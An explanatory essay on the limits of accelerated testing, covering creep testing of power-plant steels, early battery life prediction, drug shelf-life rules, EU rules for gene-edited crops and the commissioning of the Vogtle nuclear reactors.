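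EU law has delayed edited crops by about as many years as editing might save. The EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026, after more than eight years of negotiation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). The rules enter into force 20 days after publication and apply two years later, so breeders cannot use them before mid-2028.

The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 (NGT-1) covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities verify this, the law treats the plants like conventional ones, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Plants with more extensive changes fall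 into NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the rules for genetically modified organisms. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify for NGT-1, however small the edit. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists organic farming and patents among the issues that remain contentious.

For an edited wheat in NGT-1, the new law replaces a risk assessment and full authorisation with a check that the wheat belongs in that category. This saves paperwork and review time, and the breeder no longer has to run the experiments, such as comparative field trials, that supply data for a risk assessment. The wheat would still need the two or three years of official trials that the law requires for any new variety. Faster review could not shorten these trials, because they take full growing seasons.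 Regulators could ask for fewer seasons when an edit changes one gene in a variety with a long yield record, since most of what they know about the original would still apply.

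## Steel for high-temperature plants

Metallurgists can make steel wear out sooner by testing it at a higher temperature, whereas breeders cannot speed up a growing season. This accelerated ageing has given engineers useful figures for many steels. The figures for one important family were too high, however, and engineers built power plants with those steels before longer tests revealed the error.

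Creep is the slow, permanent stretching of a metal under a steady load. It becomes a problem at about half the metal's melting temperature, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020). A steam pipe at 600 °C may hold its pressure easily on the first day and burst years later at the same pressure.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code, used in many countries, that sets the highest stress a designer may put on each steel at each temperature. Kimura (2024), in *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel*, lists three limits for ordinary power plants, and the lowest of them applies:

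- the average stress that makes the steel creep by 0.01% per 1,000 hours, at which a 10-metre pipe would grow by 10 centimetres in 100,000 hours
- 67% of the average stress that breaks the steel in 100,000 hours
- 80% of the minimum stress that breaks it in 100,000 hours

A period of 100,000 hours is about 11.4 years. Power plants run for much longer, but the allowed stress is well below the breaking stress, so parts should last about 100 years or more, according to *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* (2020). New types of reactor have a design life of 60 years, for which the code requires strength values for 500,000 hours.

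NIMS, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, has been measuring creep since 1966. Its laboratory in Tsukuba has 500 machines that each pull on a hot metal bar with a constant load until the bar breaks. Some tests have lasted more than 300,000 hours, or 34 years. At the project's earlier laboratory in Tokyo, an emergency generator kept the tests going through four power cuts. The staff keep each bar within 1.5 °C of its intended temperature, since small differences can change how long a part lasts. Moreno's *HRSG DESIGN* reports calculations in which making a boiler tube 6 °C hotter shortened its expected life by up to 40%.

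### The Larson-Miller relation

Heat speeds up creep because it makes atoms move out of place more often. If a single process controls the damage, the time t to rupture under a given load is roughly

t = A e^(Q/RT),

where T is the temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant and A is a constant. Q is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

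T(log10 t − log10 A) = Q/(2.3R).

The right-hand side does not change with temperature, so the left-hand side can't either. Writing C for −log10 A and P for the fixed total gives the relation that Larson and Miller published in 1952:

P = T(C + log10 t).

Here t is in hours, and C is often close to 20 for steels. A bar that lasts 100,000 hours at 600 °C (873 K) has a P of 873 × 25, or about 21,800. Under the same load, P reaches that value after about 4,400 hours (six months) at 650 °C and 270 hours (11 days) at 700 °C. Metallurgists therefore test bars at several temperatures and loads, plot P against stress, and read off the stress that should break the steel after 100,000 hours at its working temperature.

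The answer depends heavily on C, which metallurgists estimate from the tests themselves. The table shows the life at 600 °C that two short tests would imply for different values of C.

| Test result | Life at 600 °C if C is 20 | Life at 600 °C if C is 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks after 4,400 hours at 650 °C | 100,000 hours | 420,000 hours |
| Breaks after 270 hours at 700 °C | 100,000 hours | 1.8 million hours |

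Both values of C occur in the same steel. Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, analysed 452 rupture tests of Grade 91, a steel with 9% chromium that is common in power plants. The best value of C was about 31 in tests at high stress and about 20 at low stress. Short tests mostly use high stress, because a higher load breaks the bar sooner, but pipes in service carry low stress. A metallurgist who applies the value of C from short tests to a pipe will therefore greatly overestimate how long the pipe will last.

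### Changes that short tests did not reach

Steels with 9 to 12% chromium let plants run with hotter steam and so burn less fuel. They get much of their long-term strength from tiny nitride particles scattered through the metal, which obstruct the movement of the defects that let it stretch. Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed one of these steels, Grade 91, in the 1970s, and the Kawagoe plant in Japan became its first large user in 1988.

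*Review of Z phase precipitation in 9–12 wt-%Cr steels* (Danielsen, 2016) explains that another nitride, the Z-phase, slowly forms and consumes these particles. Z-phase particles are large and far apart, so they add no strength. At working temperatures, the replacement can take decades in a steel with 9% chromium but only years in one with 12%. The best-known commercial failure was Grade 122, which has about 11 to 12% chromium. Japanese companies had used it widely in power plants, but by the time of the review they were replacing all of it with 9% steels.

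A hotter test doesn't necessarily speed up this change. In a 12% chromium test alloy, the Z-phase formed fastest at 650 °C. In a similar alloy with 9% chromium, it formed fastest at about 600 °C, so tests at 650 °C could underestimate how much would form in service. In an 11% chromium steel, the change reversed above 800 °C and the original nitride came back.

The Z-phase probably does not explain most of the weakening in Grade 91, since Danielsen found only small amounts of it in 9% steels even after very long exposure. *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (Sawada, 2026) describes another cause. The fine internal structure that hardens the steel breaks down evenly under high stress, but under low stress it breaks down first along the boundaries between the original crystal grains, where the metal stretches and cracks. A short test at high stress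 therefore causes a different kind of damage from the one that eventually breaks the pipe.

Short tests of other steels can be misleading in the same way. Sawada compares two versions of a steel with 2.25% chromium, one of which had been hardened. The hardened version was far stronger in short tests, but the two were equally strong in long ones because both had turned into the same soft structure. However, NIMS also found that short tests of a 5% chromium steel were a good guide to its long-term strength. Metallurgists cannot tell from short tests alone whether the results will hold over the long term for a given steel.

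### How much strength disappeared

In 1995 a European committee estimated that a stress of 94 megapascals (MPa) would break Grade 91 steel after 100,000 hours at 600 °C. The committee had results from 1,505 broken bars, but 84% of them had broken within 10,000 hours and only 11 had lasted more than 50,000. Ten years later it had 32 results beyond 50,000 hours, including three beyond 100,000. Cipolla and Gabrel used the larger collection to revise the estimate in *New Creep Rupture Assessment of Grade 91*.

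| Steel at 600 °C | Earlier 100,000-hour strength | Revised strength | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 91 | 94 MPa (1995) | 85 MPa (2005 data) | −10% |
| Grade 92 | 123 MPa (1999) | 113 MPa (2005) | −8% |

Even a 10% loss of strength implies a much shorter life. Grade 91 under 86 MPa would last 200,000 hours on the 1995 curve and 100,000 on one of the two revised curves.

The estimate also depended on the method of analysis, so longer tests alone did not correct it. When Cipolla and Gabrel fitted a single Larson-Miller curve to the new data, they again got 94 MPa, an overestimate they called dangerous. Two other equations, which followed the late drop in strength more closely, gave 84 and 86 MPa. In their 2025 analysis of NIMS's own tests, Kimura and colleagues got 83 to 87 MPa when they fitted all the data together, but only 78 MPa when they fitted the low-stress tests separately. They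 concluded that fitting them separately was more accurate.

Regulators and code committees then lowered the stress that designers could use. Sawada reports reductions for Grades 91, 92 and 122. *Re-Evaluation of Long-Term Creep Strength of Base Metal of ASME Grade 91* describes Japanese reviews in 2004, 2005, 2010 and 2015. *Revision of Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation of Base Metal* reports that another followed because the 2015 values for Grade 91 pipe seemed doubtful. ASME cut its values for Grade 91 in 2021. At 593 °C the reduction was 15.5% for the ordinary version and 11.6% for a version with stricter limits on composition. Moreno, an engineer at a boiler-services firm, attributes this cut mainly to mass production, because steel that only just met the specification was weaker than the steel in the original tests. Faster testing would not have prevented that part of the error.

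### Failures in power plants

In June 2004, steam leaked from a hot pipe in a Japanese power plant. Kimura reports that investigators attributed the leak to the steel's creep strength, which was lower than engineers had assumed when they set the allowed stress. Japan lowered its limits the following year and introduced a formula for estimating the remaining life of pipes already in use.

Most of the reported failures began beside welds. Welding heats a narrow band of the neighbouring steel enough to undo part of its original heat treatment, and this band then creeps faster than the rest. Engineers call the resulting cracks Type IV cracking. *Growing experience with P91/T91 forcing essential code changes* (Henry) reports about a dozen early cases in Grade 91, mostly in Britain, after only 20,000 to 40,000 hours and at temperatures below the design maximum. *Review of Type IV Cracking of Weldments*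 (Abson and Rothwell, 2013) gives a typical time to failure of 6 to 10 years. *Evaluation of Creep Strength Reduction Factors for Welded Joints* (Takahashi and Tabuchi) reports that a large Grade 122 pipe also failed in this way.

These failures are only partly evidence against accelerated ageing. Developers had tested mainly plain steel, although welds limit the strength of a pipe. In the tests that Abson and Rothwell reviewed, welded joints had between half and all of the strength of the plain steel. Researchers had demonstrated the weakness in Grade 91 by 1990. Designers could have allowed for much of this weakness without waiting for 100,000-hour results, but the codes were slow to include it. Poor heat treatment in factories and on building sites caused further damage.

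### Alloy 617 and the threefold limit

Design codes limit how far engineers may extrapolate from test data. ASME accepts extrapolation to three times the test duration, so a rating for 100,000 hours requires about 33,000 hours of data, or 3.75 years. A six-month test at 650 °C therefore cannot establish a 100,000-hour strength, whatever value the Larson-Miller relation gives. A 500,000-hour rating requires about 167,000 hours of data, or 19 years. Grade 91 already had such long tests, and in 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed 500,000-hour values for it. A new alloy would have no existing data, so it would need the full 19 years of testing for the same rating.

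The threefold limit is useful but does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Europe's 1995 data set for Grade 91 included a few tests of more than 70,000 hours, well over a third of the 100,000 hours being predicted, but the estimate was still about 10% too high. The short tests far outnumbered the long ones and had more influence on the curve.

Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, shows how long qualification takes when a committee follows the rules. In 2019 it became the first new material in about 30 years to enter ASME's code for high-temperature reactors. None of the five materials already in the code could be used above about 750 °C, whereas Alloy 617 can be used up to 950 °C.

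Idaho National Laboratory, which led the work, reports that the project took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million. Earlier research and other contributions brought the total to tens of millions of dollars over decades. Generating and analysing the data took most of the 12 years. The team had to test several batches, because alloys from different melts vary, and measure the effects of repeated heating and loading as well as creep. Balloting took the last three years. A working group, a subgroup and the full committee each had to reach agreement. Their members were volunteers who met four times a year, and few had ever approved a new high-temperature material.

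If the committees had voted immediately, the project would still have taken nine years. But the 3.75-year minimum for creep data is less than a third of the 12 years, so much of the remaining time could in principle have been saved. Engineers could start the longest tests first, run the others alongside them and show the committees results as they arrive. The next candidate is Alloy 709, a steel for several kinds of advanced reactor. *Code qualification of Alloy 709* reports that researchers finished generating the design data for its first 100,000-hour rating in 2024.

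### Ion beams in place of neutrons

Neutrons also damage metal inside a reactor core by knocking atoms out of place. Researchers measure the dose in displacements per atom, or dpa. At 100 dpa, atoms have been knocked out of place an average of 100 times each. A sample needs years to reach that dose, even in a test reactor built for the purpose, and it comes out radioactive. A beam of charged atoms, or ions, can deliver 100 dpa in days and leaves the sample much easier to handle.

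In 2014 Gary Was and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the two methods on HT9, a steel with 12% chromium. One sample had received 155 dpa in an American test reactor at an average temperature of 443 °C. The team bombarded steel from the same batch with iron ions until it reached 188 dpa, and raised the temperature to 460 °C to compensate for the faster damage. The two samples developed similar defects, particles and small holes. This result is encouraging, but the researchers already had the reactor sample to compare with. The right temperature adjustment may differ for an alloy that has never been in a reactor.

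Ion beams penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, too little for an ordinary strength or creep test. They also do not produce the helium that neutrons create when they turn some atoms into others. Helium collects in bubbles and can make metal swell or become brittle, so researchers have to inject it separately. A beam that runs for days also cannot reproduce slow changes caused by years of heat, such as the loss of strengthening nitrides. Ion beams are therefore good for rejecting weak candidates early, but approving a steel still requires reactor samples.

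### Shelf-life tests for drugs

Drug companies use heat more cautiously when they set expiry dates. Under international guidelines, a company typically stores a new drug at 25 °C and 60% humidity for at least 12 months before applying for approval. It also keeps samples at 40 °C and 75% humidity for six months. If a chemical reaction has an activation energy of 83 kilojoules per mole, the extra 15 °C makes it about five times faster, so six months at 40 °C correspond to roughly two and a half years at 25 °C.

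Regulators do not grant two and a half years on that basis. If the drug stays stable in both tests, the company can usually claim up to twice the period covered by its real-time data, but no more than 12 months beyond it, so 12 months of data support a two-year expiry date. The company continues the real-time test after approval and can extend the date later, or shorten it if the drug deteriorates early. Heated tests are less reliable for vaccines and other proteins, which may unfold at 40 °C in ways they would not in a refrigerator, so their expiry dates depend mainly on real-time data.

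Errors are also easier to correct in drugs than in steel. A company can withdraw a batch of tablets and replace it within weeks, but a plant owner who learns that a pipe is weaker than expected must run it cooler, inspect it more often or shut down the plant to replace the pipe.

### Predicting the late drop in strength

Researchers often train machine-learning models on creep databases and check them against randomly chosen results held back from training. This is a weak check of whether a model can predict the late weakening from short tests. In a collection like Europe's from 1995, a random sample would consist overwhelmingly of short tests, so a model could score well and still miss the weakening. A more convincing check would be to train the model only on bars that broke within 30,000 hours and see whether it predicted the results for bars that lasted 100,000 hours.

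Kimura and colleagues met this difficulty using conventional statistics. Their more flexible curves fitted the full set of tests better than simpler ones, but bent upwards at low stress, where they risked overestimating the steel's strength. The researchers avoided this by fitting the low-stress tests separately, which they could do because they knew that the damage changed at about half the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently. They judged all their curves against the same tests they had used to fit them, so they have not yet shown that even the best one predicts the results of longer tests.

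Machine-learning models can fail on steels unlike those in their training data. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) trained models to predict hardness using two steels and tested them on a third. When the third steel was softer than the others, decision-tree models predicted values near the lowest hardness they had been trained on, and ordinary neural networks overestimated its hardness by up to 1.7 gigapascals. A network with a built-in physical rule failed on a harder steel because the rule fixed the direction of the correction but not its size. With only two training steels, these results warn of a risk but don't establish how well larger models would do. However, a decision-tree model trained on creep strengths would have the same trouble predicting a strength lower than any in its data.

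Models of the metal's internal structure might do better, since they could represent the change before it shows up in a creep test. Danielsen describes one that calculates which nitrides are stable. It correctly identified chromium as the most important influence on the Z-phase, but it showed no effect from nickel or small amounts of niobium, although experiments found that both speed up the change. It also could not predict how long the change would take. Load affects the timing too. The Z-phase formed two to four times faster in the stretched part of a creep specimen than in the part held by the grips. Researchers need samples that have spent years under realistic loads to calibrate a model of that process, and laboratories such as NIMS already have many from earlier tests. For a new alloy, they would have to extrapolate from related alloys or, as battery researchers have tried, from its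 early behaviour under normal conditions.

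## Predicting battery life from early tests

Battery researchers have come closer than metallurgists to predicting late failure from early behaviour. A lithium-ion cell can take months to wear out in a laboratory, but researchers can often predict its life to within about 10% from a few days of measurements. The predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar cells, and they have done little to shorten tests of how batteries age when not in use.

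When a lithium-ion cell charges, lithium ions move from the positive electrode into the negative one, which is usually graphite. They move back as the cell discharges. One charge and one discharge make a cycle. A cell's capacity, the amount of charge it can deliver, shrinks with age. Its cycle life is usually defined as the number of cycles before capacity falls to 80% of the rated value.

### Ageing in use and at rest

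Cycling makes the electrodes swell and shrink, which cracks them and cuts off some of the material that stores lithium. Fast charging can also cause plating, in which lithium settles on the graphite as metal instead of entering it.

Calendar ageing happens even when a cell is at rest. The liquid between the electrodes reacts with the graphite and leaves a film that traps lithium. This matters for cars because they spend about 90% of their time parked (Lam, Cui and colleagues, *A decade of insights*, 2025).

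If a cell takes an hour to charge and an hour to discharge, 1,000 cycles take 83 days. At a third of that current, they take 250 days. A higher current shortens the test, but it also heats the cell and encourages plating, so the cell may fail for a different reason. Testing more cells at once doesn't shorten the test, because each cell has to go through its cycles in order. The tests of 359 cells in *Aging matrix visualizes complexity of battery aging across hundreds of cycling protocols* (van Vlijmen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) took more than two years.

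### A trace in the voltage curve

Most recent work on early prediction builds on *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and colleagues, 2019). The team tested 124 commercial cells of a single model, with a lithium iron phosphate positive electrode and a graphite negative electrode. They charged the cells in 72 different fast-charging patterns, which produced lifetimes from 150 to 2,300 cycles.

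Early capacity was a poor guide to how long a cell would last. After 100 cycles, 81% of the cells had slightly more capacity than at the start. The team therefore looked at how the voltage fell during each discharge. Let Q_n(V) be the charge a cell has delivered in cycle n by the time its voltage has dropped to V. The change between cycles 10 and 100 is

ΔQ(V) = Q_100(V) − Q_10(V).

The most useful measurement was the variance of ΔQ across the range of voltages. It is zero if the curve has shifted by the same amount at every voltage, and large if the change is uneven. Cells with a large variance failed early. A straight-line fit between the logarithms of the variance and cycle life predicted life with an average error of about 15% or less, whereas guessing the average life for every cell gave errors of 30% or more. With further measurements from the first 100 cycles, Severson and colleagues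 reduced the error to 9.1%. Using only the first five cycles, they could also sort cells into shorter-lived and longer-lived groups with an error of 4.9%.

The probable explanation is that these cells have more graphite than they need. Suppose the graphite has room for 120 units of lithium and the cell contains 100. Each cycle destroys room for 0.04 units and traps 0.01 units of lithium. After 100 cycles, the graphite has room for 116 units and the cell has 99 left, so capacity has barely changed. But the lithium now enters and leaves the graphite at slightly different voltages, which alters the curve. After about 670 cycles, the graphite has just enough room for the remaining lithium, about 93 units. From then on, the graphite can't hold all the lithium during charging, so some plates onto the surface and capacity falls quickly. Slow test cycles on additional cells fit this explanation,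 although other kinds of damage probably contributed.

### Letting an algorithm choose the next test

In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used early prediction to search for the best way to charge the same model of cell to 80% in ten minutes. They considered 224 charging protocols, each with a different sequence of currents. Their equipment could test 48 cells at once, and running a cell to failure took about 40 days.

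They stopped each test after 100 cycles, or four days, and predicted the cell's life. An algorithm then estimated the average life m for every protocol and the uncertainty s in that estimate. Similar protocols tend to give similar lives, so each result also improved the estimates for protocols that nobody had tested. For the next round, the algorithm chose the 48 protocols with the highest values of

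m + βs.

The larger β is, the more the algorithm favours protocols about which little is known over those that already look good. The algorithm reduced β after each round, so it explored widely at first and then concentrated on the best region. It never tested 117 of the 224 protocols.

The search took four rounds, or 16 days. Testing every protocol to failure three times would have taken about 560 days. The table separates the two savings, assuming the algorithm would still have needed four rounds if each test had run to failure.

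| Method | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every protocol to failure | 14 | 40 | 560 |
| Let the algorithm choose, but test to failure | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Test every protocol for 100 cycles | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Let the algorithm choose and test for 100 cycles | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Early prediction made the search ten times faster, and the algorithm made it another 3.5 times faster. Running tests in parallel saved more time than either, since doing all 672 full tests one after another would have taken about 74 years.

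The team then ran 45 more cells to failure under nine protocols, which would have taken about twice as long as the search. Cells charged with the system's three top-ranked protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for protocols based on earlier research. Cells on two of the other protocols lasted 870 and 880 cycles, so the search was better at finding a group of good protocols than at identifying the single best one. The top-ranked protocols also used nearly constant currents, although battery researchers had generally recommended reducing the current as the cell charges.

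The 16 days do not include the time needed to collect the training data, which came from 41 cells that the researchers had already run to failure. A team without such records would have to collect them first.

Similar algorithms can choose materials. According to UChicago PME, researchers at the University of Chicago started with 58 measurements, searched a million possible electrolytes (the liquid between the electrodes) and found four new solvents that rival the best existing ones. Each experiment could still take weeks or months. *Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction* (Vu, 2025) describes a Berkeley Lab method that reduces the number of tests by choosing those whose results are hardest to predict.

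### Predictions for unfamiliar cells

Manufacturers usually want to know how long a battery design will last before anyone has run it to failure. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained their system on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 flat pouch cells with at least 20 times the capacity. Farasis Energy USA, a battery company, supplied the pouch cells and funded the study, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026).

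The system fits a physical model to a cell's first 50 cycles to estimate properties such as how fast lithium moves through each electrode. It then predicts life from those properties, which have the same meaning in small and large cells. The researchers divided the pouch cells into 37 groups by design and test conditions. Using early data from only 26 of the groups, they predicted the average life of all 37 with an error of 7.2%. They defined life as the number of cycles until capacity fell to 90%, which is an easier target than the usual 80% because it comes sooner.

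The 11 predictions made without any cycling data were a limited test of the system. It had chosen its 26 groups from across the different cell types, so it was mostly predicting how types it had already sampled would behave at other temperatures and currents. It did not predict the life of an untried material from its recipe.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that their method would cut testing from 1,333 days to 33, but they assumed equipment that holds only eight cells at a time. With enough equipment to test every cell at once, the method would cut testing from 83 days to 4.

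Larger datasets help, but they don't eliminate the need for long tests. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) describes a model, trained on 13 lithium-ion datasets, that can predict a cell's lifetime from a single cycle. Its average error was 15% on cells held back from training. But it made large errors on big industrial lithium-ion cells and on sodium-ion and zinc-ion cells until it was retrained on some cells of each kind. After retraining, its errors were 19% to 42% lower than the best competing model's. Retraining required cells with known lifetimes, so the first cells of a new chemistry still need long tests.

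Predictions can be unreliable even for a familiar chemistry. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), one test cell lost a tenth of its capacity in 100 cycles, while the fastest-fading cell in the training data took 214 cycles to lose that much. Every method did worse on that test cell. A model with this weakness is least reliable for unusually bad designs, the ones a manufacturer most needs to catch.

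### Why batteries suited early prediction

The change in the voltage curve is a surrogate endpoint, like bone density in an osteoporosis trial, but researchers can check much more easily whether it predicts the real outcome. Every cell eventually fails, and under fast charging it fails within weeks or months, much sooner than fractures or the late weakening of steel usually appear. A laboratory can also test dozens of cells at once and record each one from its first cycle to its last.

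These records are still scarce by machine-learning standards. The largest collection so far, used in *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)*, has 977 cells. They cover 532 combinations of design and test conditions, but 418 of these combinations have only one cell, so a model can't learn from them how much nominally identical cells vary.

The trace must also appear early. Many cells lose capacity slowly and then reach a "knee", where the decline suddenly speeds up. Early data can reveal a knee caused by steady damage to the graphite, but not one caused by something that starts later, such as an owner switching to fast charging. Van Vlijmen and colleagues found that one model of cell lasted the equivalent of 44 to 994 full cycles, depending on how they charged and discharged it. Charging to a higher voltage could shorten life, lengthen it or make no difference, depending on the other settings.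 Two leaders of the 2019 study co-wrote *Battery aging assessment* (Che, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2026), which still describes reliable prediction of cycle life as a central challenge.

### Calendar ageing

Calendar ageing is harder to predict because the useful records take a decade to collect. The simplest theory assumes that lithium has to pass through the film on the graphite to make it thicker. If x is the film's thickness, it grows at a rate k/x, so x² = 2kt and the loss of capacity rises with the square root of time. Researchers often use the more general formula

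loss = a t^b,

where b is 0.5 if this theory is right. The value matters a lot for long forecasts. A cell that loses 5% of its capacity in two years will take eight years to lose 10% if b is 0.5, but only four if b is 1.

Lam and colleagues checked such forecasts using 232 commercial cells stored for up to 13 years. No single value of b fitted all the cells. Even with a separate curve for each cell, it took almost five years of data before the forecasts for 90% of the cells were accurate to within half a year. That is about 90% of the time the cells took to lose a tenth of their capacity. For one cell, the forecast was at first more than two years too short and later four years too long.

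Heating a battery speeds up ageing, but the results can mispredict its life at normal temperatures. For one Panasonic cell, tests at 45 °C and 60 °C implied that it would lose a tenth of its capacity in 128 weeks at 24 °C, but it took 231 weeks. Heated tests of Grade 91 steel overestimated its life, so a designer cannot assume that such tests are cautious.

Fast cycling tests largely leave out calendar ageing, which happens over time even when a cell is not in use. A car that travels 300 kilometres per full cycle and 15,000 kilometres a year would take 20 years to complete 1,000 cycles, which a laboratory can do in 83 days. Even modest differences in storage can matter. Attia and colleagues found that their predictions were too high, and thought this was probably because the cells had aged in storage. *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries through Consistent Parameterisation*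 (Madabattula, 2026) combined both kinds of ageing in a simulation and got lives from 0.8 to 14 years for the same type of cell, depending on its use.

### Tests for car batteries

Car makers commonly guarantee their batteries for about eight years, so they need to know about both kinds of ageing. Chahbaz, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated impedance-based aging modeling for NCA/Gr-SiOx batteries*, note that companies use ageing models when setting these guarantees. Their model, based on more than 50 cells of one type, predicted capacity loss in realistic driving tests to within 1%. They suggest that 90 days of testing may be enough to build such a model. That would save a lot of time, but 90 days is only 3% of an eight-year guarantee. Under the threefold limit that ASME applies to steel, 90 days of testing would support a forecast of nine months.

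Early prediction is therefore most useful for choosing among designs, and manufacturers still need long tests to confirm the one they choose. Suppose a company runs five rounds of design with 83 days of cycling in each, then spends two years testing the final version in storage. Replacing the full cycling tests with four-day ones makes the five rounds 20 times faster, but the whole programme only 1.5 times faster. The company could start selling before the storage tests end, but it would have to pay for replacements if the batteries aged faster than expected.

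## Starting up a reactor and ramping up a chip factory

A battery company can test hundreds of cells at once, but a power company with one new reactor has to test it under one condition after another. This sequence of tests, called commissioning, brings a finished plant to normal operation. In a chip factory, much of the waiting comes during ramp-up, the period after start-up when output and quality rise to planned levels.

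### Commissioning Vogtle Unit 3

Vogtle Units 3 and 4, in the US state of Georgia, are both Westinghouse AP1000 reactors. Most of the dates below come from four progress reports by Georgia Power, the reactors' largest owner: the *Twenty-eighth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023), the *Twenty-ninth* (2023), the *Thirtieth* (2024) and the *Thirty-First* (2024).

| Step | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
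|---|---|---|
| Hot testing without fuel | April to July 2021 | 20 March to 1 May 2023 |
| Fuel loading begins | 13 October 2022 | 17 August 2023 |
| First chain reaction | 6 March 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
| Connection to the grid | 1 April 2023 | 1 March 2024 |
| Full power | 29 May 2023 | April 2024 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |

Before loading fuel, operators bring the plant to its normal temperature and pressure. According to World Nuclear News' *Hot functional testing begins at Vogtle 4*, heat from the reactor's four coolant pumps makes enough steam to spin the turbine at full speed. All the main systems run together for the first time, and if a valve sticks or a pipe leaks, workers can repair it without radioactive fuel nearby. The tests also produce evidence for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, which authorised fuel loading at Vogtle 4 only after the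 company had reported meeting all 364 acceptance criteria in the unit's licence.

Loading Unit 3's 157 fuel assemblies took four days. Operators then heated the plant again and tested the control rods, which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. A realistic test has to wait for the fuel because the rods slide into the fuel assemblies, and operators need to know that the rods work before they start a chain reaction. They start it by raising the rods and diluting the cooling water's boron, which also absorbs neutrons. Once the reaction sustains itself, the reactor can make enough steam to generate electricity for the grid.

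Operators then raise the power in steps, stopping at 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. At each level they test the reactor, its control systems and the plant as a whole, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 reaches full power*. Some tests simulate a loss of outside power or shut the plant down suddenly. Starting at low power limits the damage if something goes wrong, because a reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down. At first this heat is about 6.5% of the reactor's previous power. For an AP1000, that is about 220 megawatts after full power and 55 megawatts after quarter power.

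### Faults that appeared during start-up

When fuel loading began, Georgia Power expected Unit 3 to enter service in the first quarter of 2023, according to YCharts' *Vogtle Unit 3 starts nuclear fuel load*. It entered service four months after that quarter ended.

The first postponement, to April, came after engineers found pipes vibrating in the cooling system. They found other faults before they had fixed the pipes, and the date moved to May or June, according to S&P Global (2023). Control-rod tests also caused problems. In June, with power testing about 95% complete, S&P Global reported that a worn seal in the main generator had pushed the date back to July. The seal was part of the system that cools the generator with hydrogen, according to WABE's *Georgia Power says Vogtle nuclear reactor delayed another month by turbine problem* (2023).

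Unit 3's start-up, from loading the first fuel assembly to commercial operation, took 291 days. Nearly half of that time, 144 days, passed before the first chain reaction. Operators needed another 26 days to connect to the grid, 58 to reach full power, and 63 for the remaining tests, repairs and a planned maintenance stop. Georgia Power's working plan for Unit 4 allowed about four months for the same sequence. If the tests take about that long when nothing breaks, faults and repairs took up more than half of Unit 3's start-up.

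Unit 3 had lost even more time before fuel loading. A schedule from late 2020 allowed three months between starting hot testing and starting fuel loading, according to the American Nuclear Society's *First fuel shipment for Vogtle-3 delivered*, but the actual gap was more than 17 months. Builders had let inspection records pile up and had to redo some of the electrical work, so the delay was organisational rather than physically necessary.

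Start-up, the months after fuel loading, made up only about 8% of the time from the reactor's first concrete in March 2013 to commercial operation. If everything before fuel loading had gone ten times faster, start-up would have made up about 45%.

### What Unit 4 saved

Unit 4's hot testing took 42 days, compared with about three months at Unit 3. Georgia Power attributes the faster testing to better test procedures, better planning of an electrical shutdown and use of an auxiliary boiler. The gap between hot testing and fuel loading shrank to 108 days, partly because builders signed off records as they worked. The time from first chain reaction to commercial operation fell from 147 days to 75.

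But Unit 4 took 181 days to get from fuel loading to its first chain reaction, compared with 144 for Unit 3. On 6 October 2023, engineers found a fault in the motor of one of the four coolant pumps, and replacing the pump took about 85 days. The company had already bought a spare and could draw on the experience of a Chinese plant that had replaced the same kind of pump. Without the spare, it would have had to wait for a manufacturer to supply one.

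Engineers then found pipe vibrations similar to those at Unit 3 and at other AP1000 reactors. They knew from earlier experience how to fix the problem, but they still had to stop to do it. Unit 4 went from fuel loading to commercial operation in 256 days, only 35 fewer than Unit 3. Without the pump fault it might have taken as little as 171 days, though some other work probably continued during the replacement.

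Repeating a design therefore saves the most time when delays come from poor procedures or design mistakes, and less when they come from a fault in one particular motor.

### RAND's study of first-of-a-kind plants

Chemical plants start up in a similar order. Engineers first run the equipment with air or water, then test it at operating temperature and pressure, and finally add the real materials. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) examined how well startup went at 44 plants in North America. The study was done for RAND, an American research institute, using data from 34 chemical, oil and mineral companies. Most of the plants used technology that was new in commercial operation.

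Companies had planned about three and a half months for start-up. It took seven months on average, although most plants finished within four. A few very slow plants, the slowest of which took 34 months, account for much of the overrun. Design mistakes were generally the most serious cause of trouble, and engineers usually discovered them only at start-up.

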